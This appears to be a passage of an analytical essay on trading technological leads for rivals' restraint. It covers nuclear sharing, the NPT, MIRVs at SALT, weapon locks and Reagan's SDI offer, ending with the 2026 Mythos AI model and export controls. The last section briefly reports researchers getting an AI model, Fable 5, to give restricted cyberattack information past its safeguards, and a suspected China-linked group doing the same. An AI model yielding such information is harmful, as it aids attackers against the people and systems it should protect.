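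The promise of civilian technology in Article IV was also fairly easy to believe, because suppliers earned money and goodwill by keeping it. A country that one supplier disappointed could often turn to another. But the article does not specify which technologies a supplier must share or when. From the mid-1970s, the main suppliers restricted exports of equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, which many developing countries regarded as a breach. They could complain, or build the equipment themselves at great cost. Article V's promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions was never carried out, because such explosions never proved useful enough.

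Article VI was the least believable promise. It calls for negotiations but sets no deadline, requires no result, and provides no penalty. The nuclear states had little reason to disarm for the sake of countries that could not threaten them. The world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, then fell steeply, mainly because relations between Washington and Moscow improved.

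The members without nuclear weapons had one source of leverage, because the treaty was set to last 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for promises that included a treaty banning nuclear tests, and so gave up their best chance to demand more. Governments signed the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force.

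Any member can still leave the treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. Leaving would hurt most countries, but civilian technology makes the threat to leave more believable. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, which gives the nuclear states a lasting reason to keep them content. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* uses the treaty as its example for this reason. The same ability also makes cheating easier. A country that can extract plutonium from its reactor fuel has gained some power, although the suppliers thought they could share the benefits of reactors without changing the balance of power.

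### India's test

India was the clearest example of that danger. In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission sold India ten tons of heavy water for Cirus, a research reactor that Canada was helping to build. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the Americans were keen for a contract because they worried that India might otherwise move closer to the communist countries. They offered the heavy water four years before the reactor was ready. Between 1954 and 1974 the United States gave India more than $93 million in nuclear loans and grants, most of it for a power station at Tarapur.

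In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi warned a State Department adviser that, without effective international controls, "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had plutonium. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, had asked the United States that January for information on the effects of nuclear explosions. American officials refused, but never suspected that he wanted a bomb. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the Cirus reactor and called it a peaceful explosion.

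India's 1974 nuclear test did not break the 1968 treaty because India had never joined it. Much of the American help had come years earlier, in return for little more than an assurance of peaceful use. India had kept the benefits and its freedom to build a bomb. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export rules, but neither step could recover the plutonium or undo what Indian scientists had learned.

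### Whether sharing bought restraint

Studies across many countries have linked civilian nuclear aid to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to succeed in building them. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) found a similar link for IAEA technical aid projects on the fuel cycle, the chain of processes that produces reactor fuel and deals with it after use.

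Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig had linked the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of aid, such as help with enrichment or bomb design. If he is right, ordinary civilian technology is safer to offer than Fuhrmann's results suggest.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) compared countries that ran or were building nuclear power stations with countries that did neither. Those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, among countries that pursued them, to succeed.

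These results seem to conflict because they measure different things. A country can sign cooperation agreements, train physicists and run a research reactor without having a power station. Israel has nuclear weapons but no nuclear power, and India's first device used plutonium from a research reactor. Quite possibly, early training and research reactors helped some countries toward a bomb, while power stations made little difference.

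Governments interested in a bomb also have more reason to ask for help, as Bhabha did, so some of the apparent effect of aid in all the studies may come from already wanting a weapon. Researchers can allow for known influences, such as a hostile neighbour, but they cannot observe a government's private intentions. They also have few successes to study, because only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons.

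More fundamentally, these comparisons measure whether countries that received help were more likely to build weapons. They do not test a bargain, although the treaty's supporters argue that help persuades countries not to build weapons. Testing that claim would have required suppliers to give technology to countries because they accepted limits and to withhold it from similar countries that refused.

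*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann's study of more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that suppliers used them mainly to strengthen allies and other useful relationships. It found very little support for the idea that concern about proliferation guided their choices. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, 2019) reaches a related conclusion, tracing superpower sharing to competition for the loyalty of other states. The supply of heavy water to India fits that account well.

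This competition made the sharing more dependable, because neither superpower wanted the other to be the only supplier. But it also made the sharing a poor reward for restraint, because a supplier that fears losing a customer to its rival will hesitate to punish that customer for breaking the rules.

### Safeguards and alliances

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Ten countries have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. Vermeer counts this low total as a success for nuclear governance. Sharing civilian nuclear technology may have helped keep the number low, but so did inspections, threats and alliances.

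Miller argues that a nuclear power programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. The country buys material and equipment from foreign firms, intelligence agencies can watch its reactors and scientists, and inspectors usually visit its plants. A country with nuclear power also has more to lose from sanctions. On this view, sharing nuclear technology helped limit proliferation by making countries easier to monitor and pressure, whether or not it earned their goodwill.

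According to the Arms Control Association's article, the system that grew out of Atoms for Peace detected and defeated efforts to turn civilian material to military use in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Washington had unusual influence there because South Korea relied on American troops for its defence. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own bombs. India had no such protector, and China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964.

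Alliances are probably a large part of the explanation, but a leader cannot offer one to its main rival. The United States could promise to defend South Korea from its enemies, but it could not credibly make the same promise to the Soviet Union, whose main enemy was the United States.

Stafford and Trager write that civilian assistance helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to forgo or give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine had Soviet warheads on its territory when it became independent in 1991. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send them to Russia for dismantling, and Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return. The fuel was to arrive as the warheads left, so either side could stop if the other did. By June 1996 all the warheads had gone. In December 1994 Russia had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. That promise had no end date, and Ukraine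 had no warheads left to withhold when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

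## Multiple-warhead missiles, a short lead that was not traded away

The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no limits on American or Soviet weapons. The two governments began negotiating directly over those in November 1969, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). By then the United States was testing a missile that could carry several warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), and send each to a different target. The Soviet Union had nothing like it, so for a few years the United States again had a technological monopoly. This time its rival was close to parity in missiles and could destroy American cities whatever happened, so both sides could risk more on a bargain than in 1946.

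### Why MIRVs reward striking first

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything destroys 50 silos and has nothing left, while its victim still has 50 missiles. If each missile carries three warheads, 67 missiles can destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker keeps 33. In a crisis, each government would then have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. Former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy called such a missile a "good killer, but not a good survivor," as quoted in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history of the American decision.

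The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968 and finished testing in the summer of 1970. Potter (1977) dates the first deployment to about 1970, while Kieninger gives 1971 or 1972. The earlier date is more likely, because American advisers were already writing about pausing and resuming the work in December 1970. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deployed them in 1974. The American lead was about five years in testing and four in deployment, roughly as long as the atomic monopoly.

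### What a flight test reveals

Nobody can tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carries, but satellites and radar can follow a test flight, and no government would rely on a system that had never flown. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum from March 1970, Spiers (1970) argued that a ban verified by watching flights would have to cover tests of every kind of multiple warhead, including the cruder sort that cannot aim at separate targets. He also wanted both countries to announce their remaining missile tests in advance and keep them to agreed ranges. None of these measures required inspectors on Soviet soil.

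But the method works only against a country that has not finished testing, and each successful American test made American compliance harder to check. Spiers noted that the United States could already deploy its MIRVs with confidence without further tests. A test ban would have let Washington see whether the Soviet Union was acquiring MIRVs, but Moscow would have learned very little about whether the United States was installing its own.

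In June 1969 that problem was still small. According to Kieninger, the United States had flown only seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman land-based missile and planned 21 more over the next year. Gerard Smith, who headed the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation, proposed that both countries "stop where we are." They would build no more missile launchers and give up MIRVs and missile defences. Smith warned that if an agreement left MIRVs out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

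President Nixon forbade Smith to propose a moratorium on MIRV tests to the Soviets. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had told him that a moratorium would limit his options, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. When the talks opened in Helsinki that November, the American delegation had orders not to raise MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either. Smith thought the Soviets might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to do so.

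### The two drafts of 1970

In March 1970 Nixon ordered officials to prepare four negotiating positions, only one of which banned MIRVs, according to *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, published by the Office of the Historian in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. When the talks moved to Vienna in April, each side proposed a ban that the other was bound to dislike. A committee of outside presidential advisers, chaired by John McCloy, later recommended combining the two proposals.

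| | American draft | Soviet draft | McCloy's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Production | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None | None |

The American draft banned testing, which the United States had almost finished but the Soviet Union still had to do. The Soviet draft banned production, which the United States had yet to carry out. A member of the American delegation told WGBH that under the American draft, the United States could have made "thousands and thousands of MIRVs quite legally" and stored them, while the Soviet Union could not have tested one. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States could have quickly fitted the stored warheads to its missiles.

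The Soviet draft would have stopped American production while Soviet engineers caught up. It also relied on a promise nobody could verify, since factories can make warheads out of sight. American officials had good reason to object to that, and in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) they blamed the Soviet terms for the failure to limit MIRVs. Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled Kissinger teasing him that it was very smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had.

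The American demand for on-site inspection was less defensible. Kieninger finds that Kissinger added it to make sure Moscow would refuse, and Dobrynin thought so too. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) adds that the Americans wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites and have early warning radars dismantled. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give Washington "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations." Some officials believed inspectors were necessary, mainly because they feared the Soviets would secretly turn anti-aircraft missiles into missile defences. But McCloy's committee studied the question and told Nixon in June 1970 that inspectors would add very little to what the United States could see for itself.

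### The reasons for keeping the lead

The Senate had asked for something much broader. In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, had urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on MIRV tests. In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution calling for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Kissinger resented and ignored this advice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist*.

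Officials gave several reasons for going ahead. The first was the missile defence the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, which MIRVs could overwhelm with more warheads than it could shoot down. That was a reason to limit defences and MIRVs together, as Smith had proposed. The two countries limited missile defences in 1972, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs.

A better reason was the growing number of Soviet missiles. The United States had added none since 1967, while the Soviet force of land-based missiles grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. MIRVs were the only new American strategic programme under way, and a cheap way to add warheads without adding missiles. Giving them up would have left Washington with little to counter the Soviet buildup unless the bargain also stopped that buildup,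 as Smith had wanted.

Some officials suggested it was already too late. The Soviet Union had tested its large SS-9 missile with three warheads, and a Pentagon witness told Congress in 1969 that it might deploy them without further flight tests. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, points out that these warheads were not MIRVs, though they could have been forerunners.

The agreement that Nixon signed in May 1972 limited missile launchers for five years but did not limit MIRVs. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office attributes the gap to the American advantage in warheads, accuracy and MIRVs. The United States therefore got some use out of its lead in the bargaining, as a reason to accept a larger Soviet force. Kissinger assured senators that the country would stay ahead in warheads throughout the five years even if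 the Soviets deployed MIRVs. But a larger American total would not reduce the danger to American silos, which depended on how many accurate warheads the Soviet Union had.

### McCloy's standstill

On 1 December 1970 McCloy wrote to Nixon that the United States was losing what might be the last chance to prevent Soviet MIRVs. The Soviet delegation had just repeated its offer of a ban on production and deployment, and McCloy wanted the United States to accept the offer and add a ban on flight tests. Washington had never proposed a test ban without inspectors, so nobody knew how the Soviet leaders would respond to one.

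McCloy also suggested a way to gain time. For a fixed period, the United States would restrain its MIRV deployment and the Soviet Union would stop test flights. American satellites and radar would detect any Soviet test, and the United States would stay ready to resume work at once. As a staged transfer, this was much better than either side's 1946 proposals on the order of concessions, because both sides would have acted at the same time and could easily have reversed course. But Moscow could not have monitored the American pause nearly as well as Washington could monitor the Soviet one.

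Kissinger (1970) replied on Christmas Eve that the Soviets had been "extremely coy" when American negotiators probed them, and that their proposal seemed a formality. He also thought their programme had advanced and they might already have started deploying MIRVs. In fact they were more than two years from their first test.

### Would Moscow have agreed?

Kissinger's doubts had some basis. In 1964 the Soviet Union had rejected President Johnson's proposal to freeze missile numbers, which would have kept it behind the United States, and it then put off talks until it was near parity. Its own 1970 draft left it free to test. Under a test ban that year, the Soviet Union would have had to go without a weapon the Americans had already mastered. Spiers, who favoured a ban, warned that the Soviets might refuse for that reason.

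On the other side, the delegate whom WGBH interviewed said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even knowing that it would leave the Americans ahead. Officials' claims about what their government might have done are weak evidence. But Moscow did have a motive to accept a ban, because land-based missiles made up a larger share of its deterrent than of the American one, so American MIRVs threatened it more.

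The delegate also recalled that the Americans in Vienna asked Washington for permission to add a production ban to their draft, and that Washington refused. The ban would have brought the draft close to what McCloy wanted. The Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* lists a request from Smith on 20 May for more freedom to explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position. This may be the same request.

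A Soviet refusal seems fairly likely for late 1970 but much less certain for mid-1969, when the American tests were only a quarter done and a halt would have left neither side with a finished weapon. Potter calls it a myth that the chance disappeared once the Americans finished testing. Nixon and Kissinger's behaviour also undercuts the defence that Moscow would have said no, because they would not have needed to add conditions to ensure a refusal if they had been confident of one.

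### Soviet MIRVs and Kissinger's regret

By 1973 the United States had recently put MIRVs on its own missiles and was trying to stop the Soviet Union from doing the same. That April, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* gave Nixon three options for limiting MIRVs. Under one, the Soviet Union would keep its larger number of missiles but put no MIRVs on its land-based ones, while the United States kept its advantage. In May, Kissinger took a proposal of this kind to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who flatly rejected it. In private Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward."

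The Soviet Union began deploying multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger than the American ones, so each could carry more. Spiers had estimated that the SS-9 could lift seven times as much as Minuteman, and that without an agreement the Soviet Union could have more than 3,000 warheads able to destroy silos by the end of the decade. American planners now had to assume that a first strike might eventually destroy most of the Minuteman force. The United States would still have had its submarines and bombers, and the researcher Pavel Podvig has disputed that this "window of vulnerability" ever existed. But American officials believed in it, and their belief drove demands for expensive new weapons.

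The lead was also no longer useful in bargaining. Kissinger considered giving up a new bomber or a new submarine programme in exchange for Soviet restraint. In November 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed to a limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side, which was far too high to protect either side's silos.

A few days later, according to Arms Control Wonk, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told senators that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs.

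He had thought about the implications at the time. On 13 July 1970 he sent Nixon a memorandum explaining how exposed American missiles would become once the Soviets had MIRVs. The Office of the Historian lists what is apparently the same paper. An aide, Winston Lord, remarked that the paper's forecast was negative enough to raise the question of why the United States wanted an agreement at all. Nixon read it on 24 July, while the talks in Vienna were still going on. He called it "a very thoughtful paper" and suggested showing it only to the statutory members of the National Security Council, if to anyone.

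## American offers to share weapon safety devices and missile defence

Several years before it decided to keep MIRVs for itself, the United States let the Soviet Union learn about a lock that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Twenty years later, President Reagan made Moscow a far bigger offer, to share a defence against ballistic missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Reagan in person that he could not take the offer seriously.

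### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it. By 1960 some American bombs in Europe hung on allied aircraft guarded by only a few American soldiers, which alarmed members of Congress who toured the bases. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons assigned to NATO forces.

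Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too. A Soviet officer who fired a missile on his own authority could have killed millions of Americans, and Washington might have retaliated, believing Moscow had ordered the attack. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan.

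According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the United States shared the basic designs of its warhead locks. It withheld the detailed engineering that makes a lock hard to bypass, because sharing it would have revealed how American warheads worked and perhaps how to defeat their locks.

Soviet engineers could build a lock from the basic idea and test it themselves, so the Soviet Union did not have to rely on American assurances. A finished American device would have been harder to accept because it might have contained a hidden way to disable the weapon.

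Sharing lock technology carried some risk, because a government that trusts its locks may move weapons closer to a border or keep more of them ready to fire. But poor Soviet control of the arsenal was a greater danger to the United States, and locks don't add to a weapon's range or power. Civilian nuclear assistance, by contrast, sometimes supplied the plutonium for a bomb.

### Ding's four cases

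*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four occasions when the United States considered giving this kind of help. The United States shared the basic idea of the PAL with the Soviet Union in the 1960s and helped Russia with more advanced safety and security measures in the 1990s. It withheld advanced locks from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after 2001.

Ding finds that rivals can share simple safety techniques more easily than complex ones. A speech or a sketch can convey a simple technique, but a complex one may require engineers from both countries to work together on the details of particular weapons, and each side may give away secrets. This collaboration requires trust between the scientists, which American and Russian weapons laboratories built up after the Soviet collapse.

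Four American cases cannot show how much complexity matters by itself, because they also differed in other ways. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and American officials badly wanted to keep its weapons from going missing. Relations with China were worse, and Pakistan feared hidden switches in American equipment. The Russian case still shows that rivals, or recent rivals, can share complex techniques when both governments want it enough.

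RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the PAL case that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it warns that help meant to make Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable, and suggests that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting. AI differs from nuclear locks in this respect, because a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army.

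The expert contacts are weak even in nuclear security. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official work there, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries met there unofficially in July 2026.

### Reagan's offer

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find a way to shoot down ballistic missiles. Within a week he suggested that a future president could offer the finished system to the Soviet Union. When he defended the idea in a televised debate in 1984, his opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to giving Moscow America's most advanced technology.

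Soviet leaders feared that an American missile shield would make an American first strike more attractive. If the shield stopped nine missiles in ten, 100 would get through when the Soviet Union fired 1,000. If an American first strike had left the Soviet Union only 50 missiles, five would get through, and an American president might think that a tolerable risk. Sharing the technology would largely remove this advantage, because a Soviet shield would stop most of the American first strike.

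Reagan offered to share missile defence with Gorbachev at their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985. Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

In the summer of 1986 the White House worked out what sharing missile defence might involve. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Reagan's guidance in June was to share the system after both countries had witnessed tests of it. In *Memorandum for the Record*, Defense Secretary Weinberger that month described a plan in which the two countries would eliminate their own missiles and the United States would make the defence available "to them and to the world" once it knew the system worked against missiles from other countries.

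Reagan's letter to Gorbachev of 25 July promised less. Until the end of 1991, both countries would limit themselves to the research, development and testing allowed by the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a missile shield would have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks on the plan failed, the country could give six months' notice and deploy the shield anyway. The letter therefore required the leading country to make an offer but not to carry it out, and a country that wanted to keep its shield to itself could wait for the talks to fail.

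### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the American notes in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan offered on the first afternoon to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as the two countries eliminated ballistic missiles.

He also argued that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it had offered to put them under international control, and that it could have dictated to the whole world but did not. A Soviet leader was unlikely to see that offer, the Baruch Plan, as proof of American generosity. Gorbachev moved on to his next question.

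At the end of the session Reagan suggested that both countries go ahead with their own defences, and that the Soviets share theirs if it turned out better. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an edited text of the same notes, Gorbachev replied that he was sorry but could not take the President seriously about sharing. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", so giving away the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would abandon the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

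The talks broke down the next day over testing. *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks Part 4* (1993), a translation of the Soviet record by FBIS, an American government service, shows that both men accepted a ten-year period in which neither country would leave the ABM Treaty. Both countries would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate most or all of the rest by the end of 1996. At one point the two men agreed in principle to abolish all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory for the ten years, and Reagan refused.

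Reagan repeated during this session that the United States was ready to share its research results, but this did not address Gorbachev's main objection, which was to the order of events. The Soviet Union would be destroying its missiles while the United States tested a shield in space and prepared to deploy it once the ten years ended. Gorbachev said people would call him a fool if he went home with that deal. Reagan replied that American missiles would be gone too, so the shield could not cover an attack. That was a reasonable answer if both countries disarmed, but Gorbachev would have had to judge ten years in advance whether the United States would disarm and then share its shield. By the time he found out, he would have given up most of his means of responding.

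*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of documents from both governments, reports that the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov had made the same objection during the overnight talks between officials. He told the Americans that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

### Whether Gorbachev was right to disbelieve it

The remark about milk factories was probably an exaggeration, but Western countries had jointly restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc since 1950. A 1974 presidential directive barred the sale of the most powerful American computers, and a working missile defence would have needed very powerful ones. Reagan himself had restricted sales of oil and gas equipment after the Polish government imposed martial law in 1981.

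The comparison with drilling equipment isn't quite fair to Reagan. Washington restricted that equipment because it saw no benefit in a stronger Soviet economy, whereas Reagan thought sharing missile defence would help rid both countries of missiles, so he could have believed in both policies. But any transfer would have had to get past officials and members of Congress who had spent years blocking much smaller ones.

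Reagan's offer seemed sincere to Savranskaya and Blanton, but many of his officials were reluctant to bargain over SDI. At a White House meeting on 12 June, Weinberger said the United States should not bargain over it, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Planning Group Meeting*. In a message about the July letter, published by the State Department, the White House insisted that SDI was "NOT a bargaining chip". Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser who led the American side in the overnight talks at Reykjavik, had doubts about SDI itself, according to War on the Rocks.

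Eight days after the summit, the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* reported that John Poindexter, the national security adviser, had told foreign journalists that sharing did not mean giving the Soviet Union technical documentation on SDI, according to a translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library. *Izvestiya* had good reason to embarrass the White House, but Reagan's own wording allowed the same interpretation. A promise to share "benefits" could mean handing over designs or using an American system to shoot down missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. In the second case, Soviet safety would have depended on American operators.

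Reagan's promise also depended on his successors. He had a little over two years left in office and could not run again, and under his own proposal the United States could not have deployed a shield before the end of 1996, after three more presidential elections. He told Gorbachev that the leaders of that time might decide the system was too expensive and give it up. A ratified treaty would have bound his successors more firmly than his word, but it would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a later government could have left it, as the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

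The United States also had no working missile defence to share yet. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* reports that SDI officials' first plan consisted mainly of theoretical components, and that by 1988 defence specialists had returned the programme to laboratory research. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 with the shield still unbuilt. A leader gives up almost nothing by offering to share a system that may never exist, so Gorbachev could infer very little from the offer about what the United States would do if the system worked.

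Gorbachev was therefore right to doubt that a Soviet shield would ever arrive, but he may have been wrong to dismiss the offer so quickly. Savranskaya and Blanton expect that if he had accepted it, the American military and foreign policy establishment would have objected furiously, while public opinion, especially in Europe, would have supported the deal. In his television address after the summit, published by RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, Reagan said he had offered to let Soviet observers attend the tests. Gorbachev could have asked for a date and a list of tests. This small, immediate request would have required no concession from him and would have shown whether Washington would deliver even that much, but it would not have settled the dispute over testing in space.

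By 30 October 1986 the Soviet leadership was considering a proposal to allow SDI tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile shield cheaply, which made both the threat from SDI and the American offer to share it less important. Gorbachev later separated SDI from the talks on medium-range missiles, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate those missiles, verified by inspectors. The treaty did not depend on any American promise to share technology.

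### Why the lock was easier to give

The United States gave up very little by sharing the idea of a permissive action link, which added no explosive power to Soviet weapons and revealed no details of American warheads. A missile shield, by contrast, would have been among the most valuable military technologies in the world, and sharing its design would have taught Soviet engineers how to defeat it. It might also have helped them attack satellites, since virtually all the weapons being developed under SDI could destroy them, according to another Soviet commentary in the DTIC collection. The better the shield worked, the more reason a later president would have had not to share it.

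The Soviet Union could also see at once what it had received from McNaughton's speech. Soviet observers at an SDI test could have confirmed that an interceptor hit its target, but not that the version Moscow later received would be as good, or that the United States wasn't keeping a better one. Supervised access to AI for defensive use falls between these cases, because the rival can test what it receives but the leader can withdraw it.

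Washington also gained from every Soviet weapon that had a lock, whatever else Moscow did. It would gain from a Soviet shield only if Moscow gave up its missiles in return. Under Reagan's plan, Moscow would have destroyed those missiles before delivery was due, so Washington would by then have lost much of its reason to deliver.

The United States did not ask the Soviet Union to stop a programme, admit an inspector or do anything else in return for the PAL technology. The case therefore shows that a leader can give a rival useful technology, but not that doing so can persuade the rival to show restraint. Reagan offered to share missile defence in exchange for restraint, and he was asking the Soviet Union to give up most of its deterrent.

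## The Mythos model and the length of the American lead in AI

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software, and write programs to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled people. Like a missile shield, it could protect a country or make attacking one easier. A bank could use the model to find and repair its own weak points, but a thief could also use it to find them.

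According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirms a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

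Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a model as good. None of the 11 was Chinese. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay from the same month, reports that Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match the model within six to twelve months. That meant between October 2026 and April 2027.

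The United States therefore had a small technological monopoly, although Anthropic barely had one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found more mixed results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the two models do about equally well on hacking puzzles, but that Mythos Preview scores 57% on building exploits and GPT-5.5 scores 41%.

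The American government did not control this monopoly as it had controlled the atomic one, and it was on poor terms with the owner, Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military uses, and in March the Pentagon named it a "supply chain risk", according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

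### The request in Singapore

That April the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a closed meeting in Singapore, an unofficial dialogue of the kind that often prepares the way for formal talks. Anthropic officials refused a Chinese think tank representative who pressed them for access to Mythos. The New York Times reported the exchange in May. Telecomlive's summary of the report, *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, says that the news alarmed officials at the National Security Council and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

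If they were right, China asked for the technology when the American lead was near its greatest, and nobody on the American side said what they would want in return. Refusing full access was sensible, because China could have used the model to find flaws in American systems as well as its own. But Anthropic could only say yes or no, because a company cannot ask China to restrain its hackers or AI laboratories in exchange.

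Chinese officials and companies continued to show concern. In June the security firm 360 said it had built a domestic answer to Mythos and called this a capability China could not do without, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The firm sells security software, so it had reason to exaggerate both the danger and what its tools could do. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

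### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, had safeguards meant to block its strongest hacking abilities. The order covered even non-citizens living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said the order forced it to switch off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

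Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, traces the shutdown order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Press reports said the government also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same trick. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it, and that the trick was narrow and would probably work on GPT-5.5 too. According to a person familiar with the company, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

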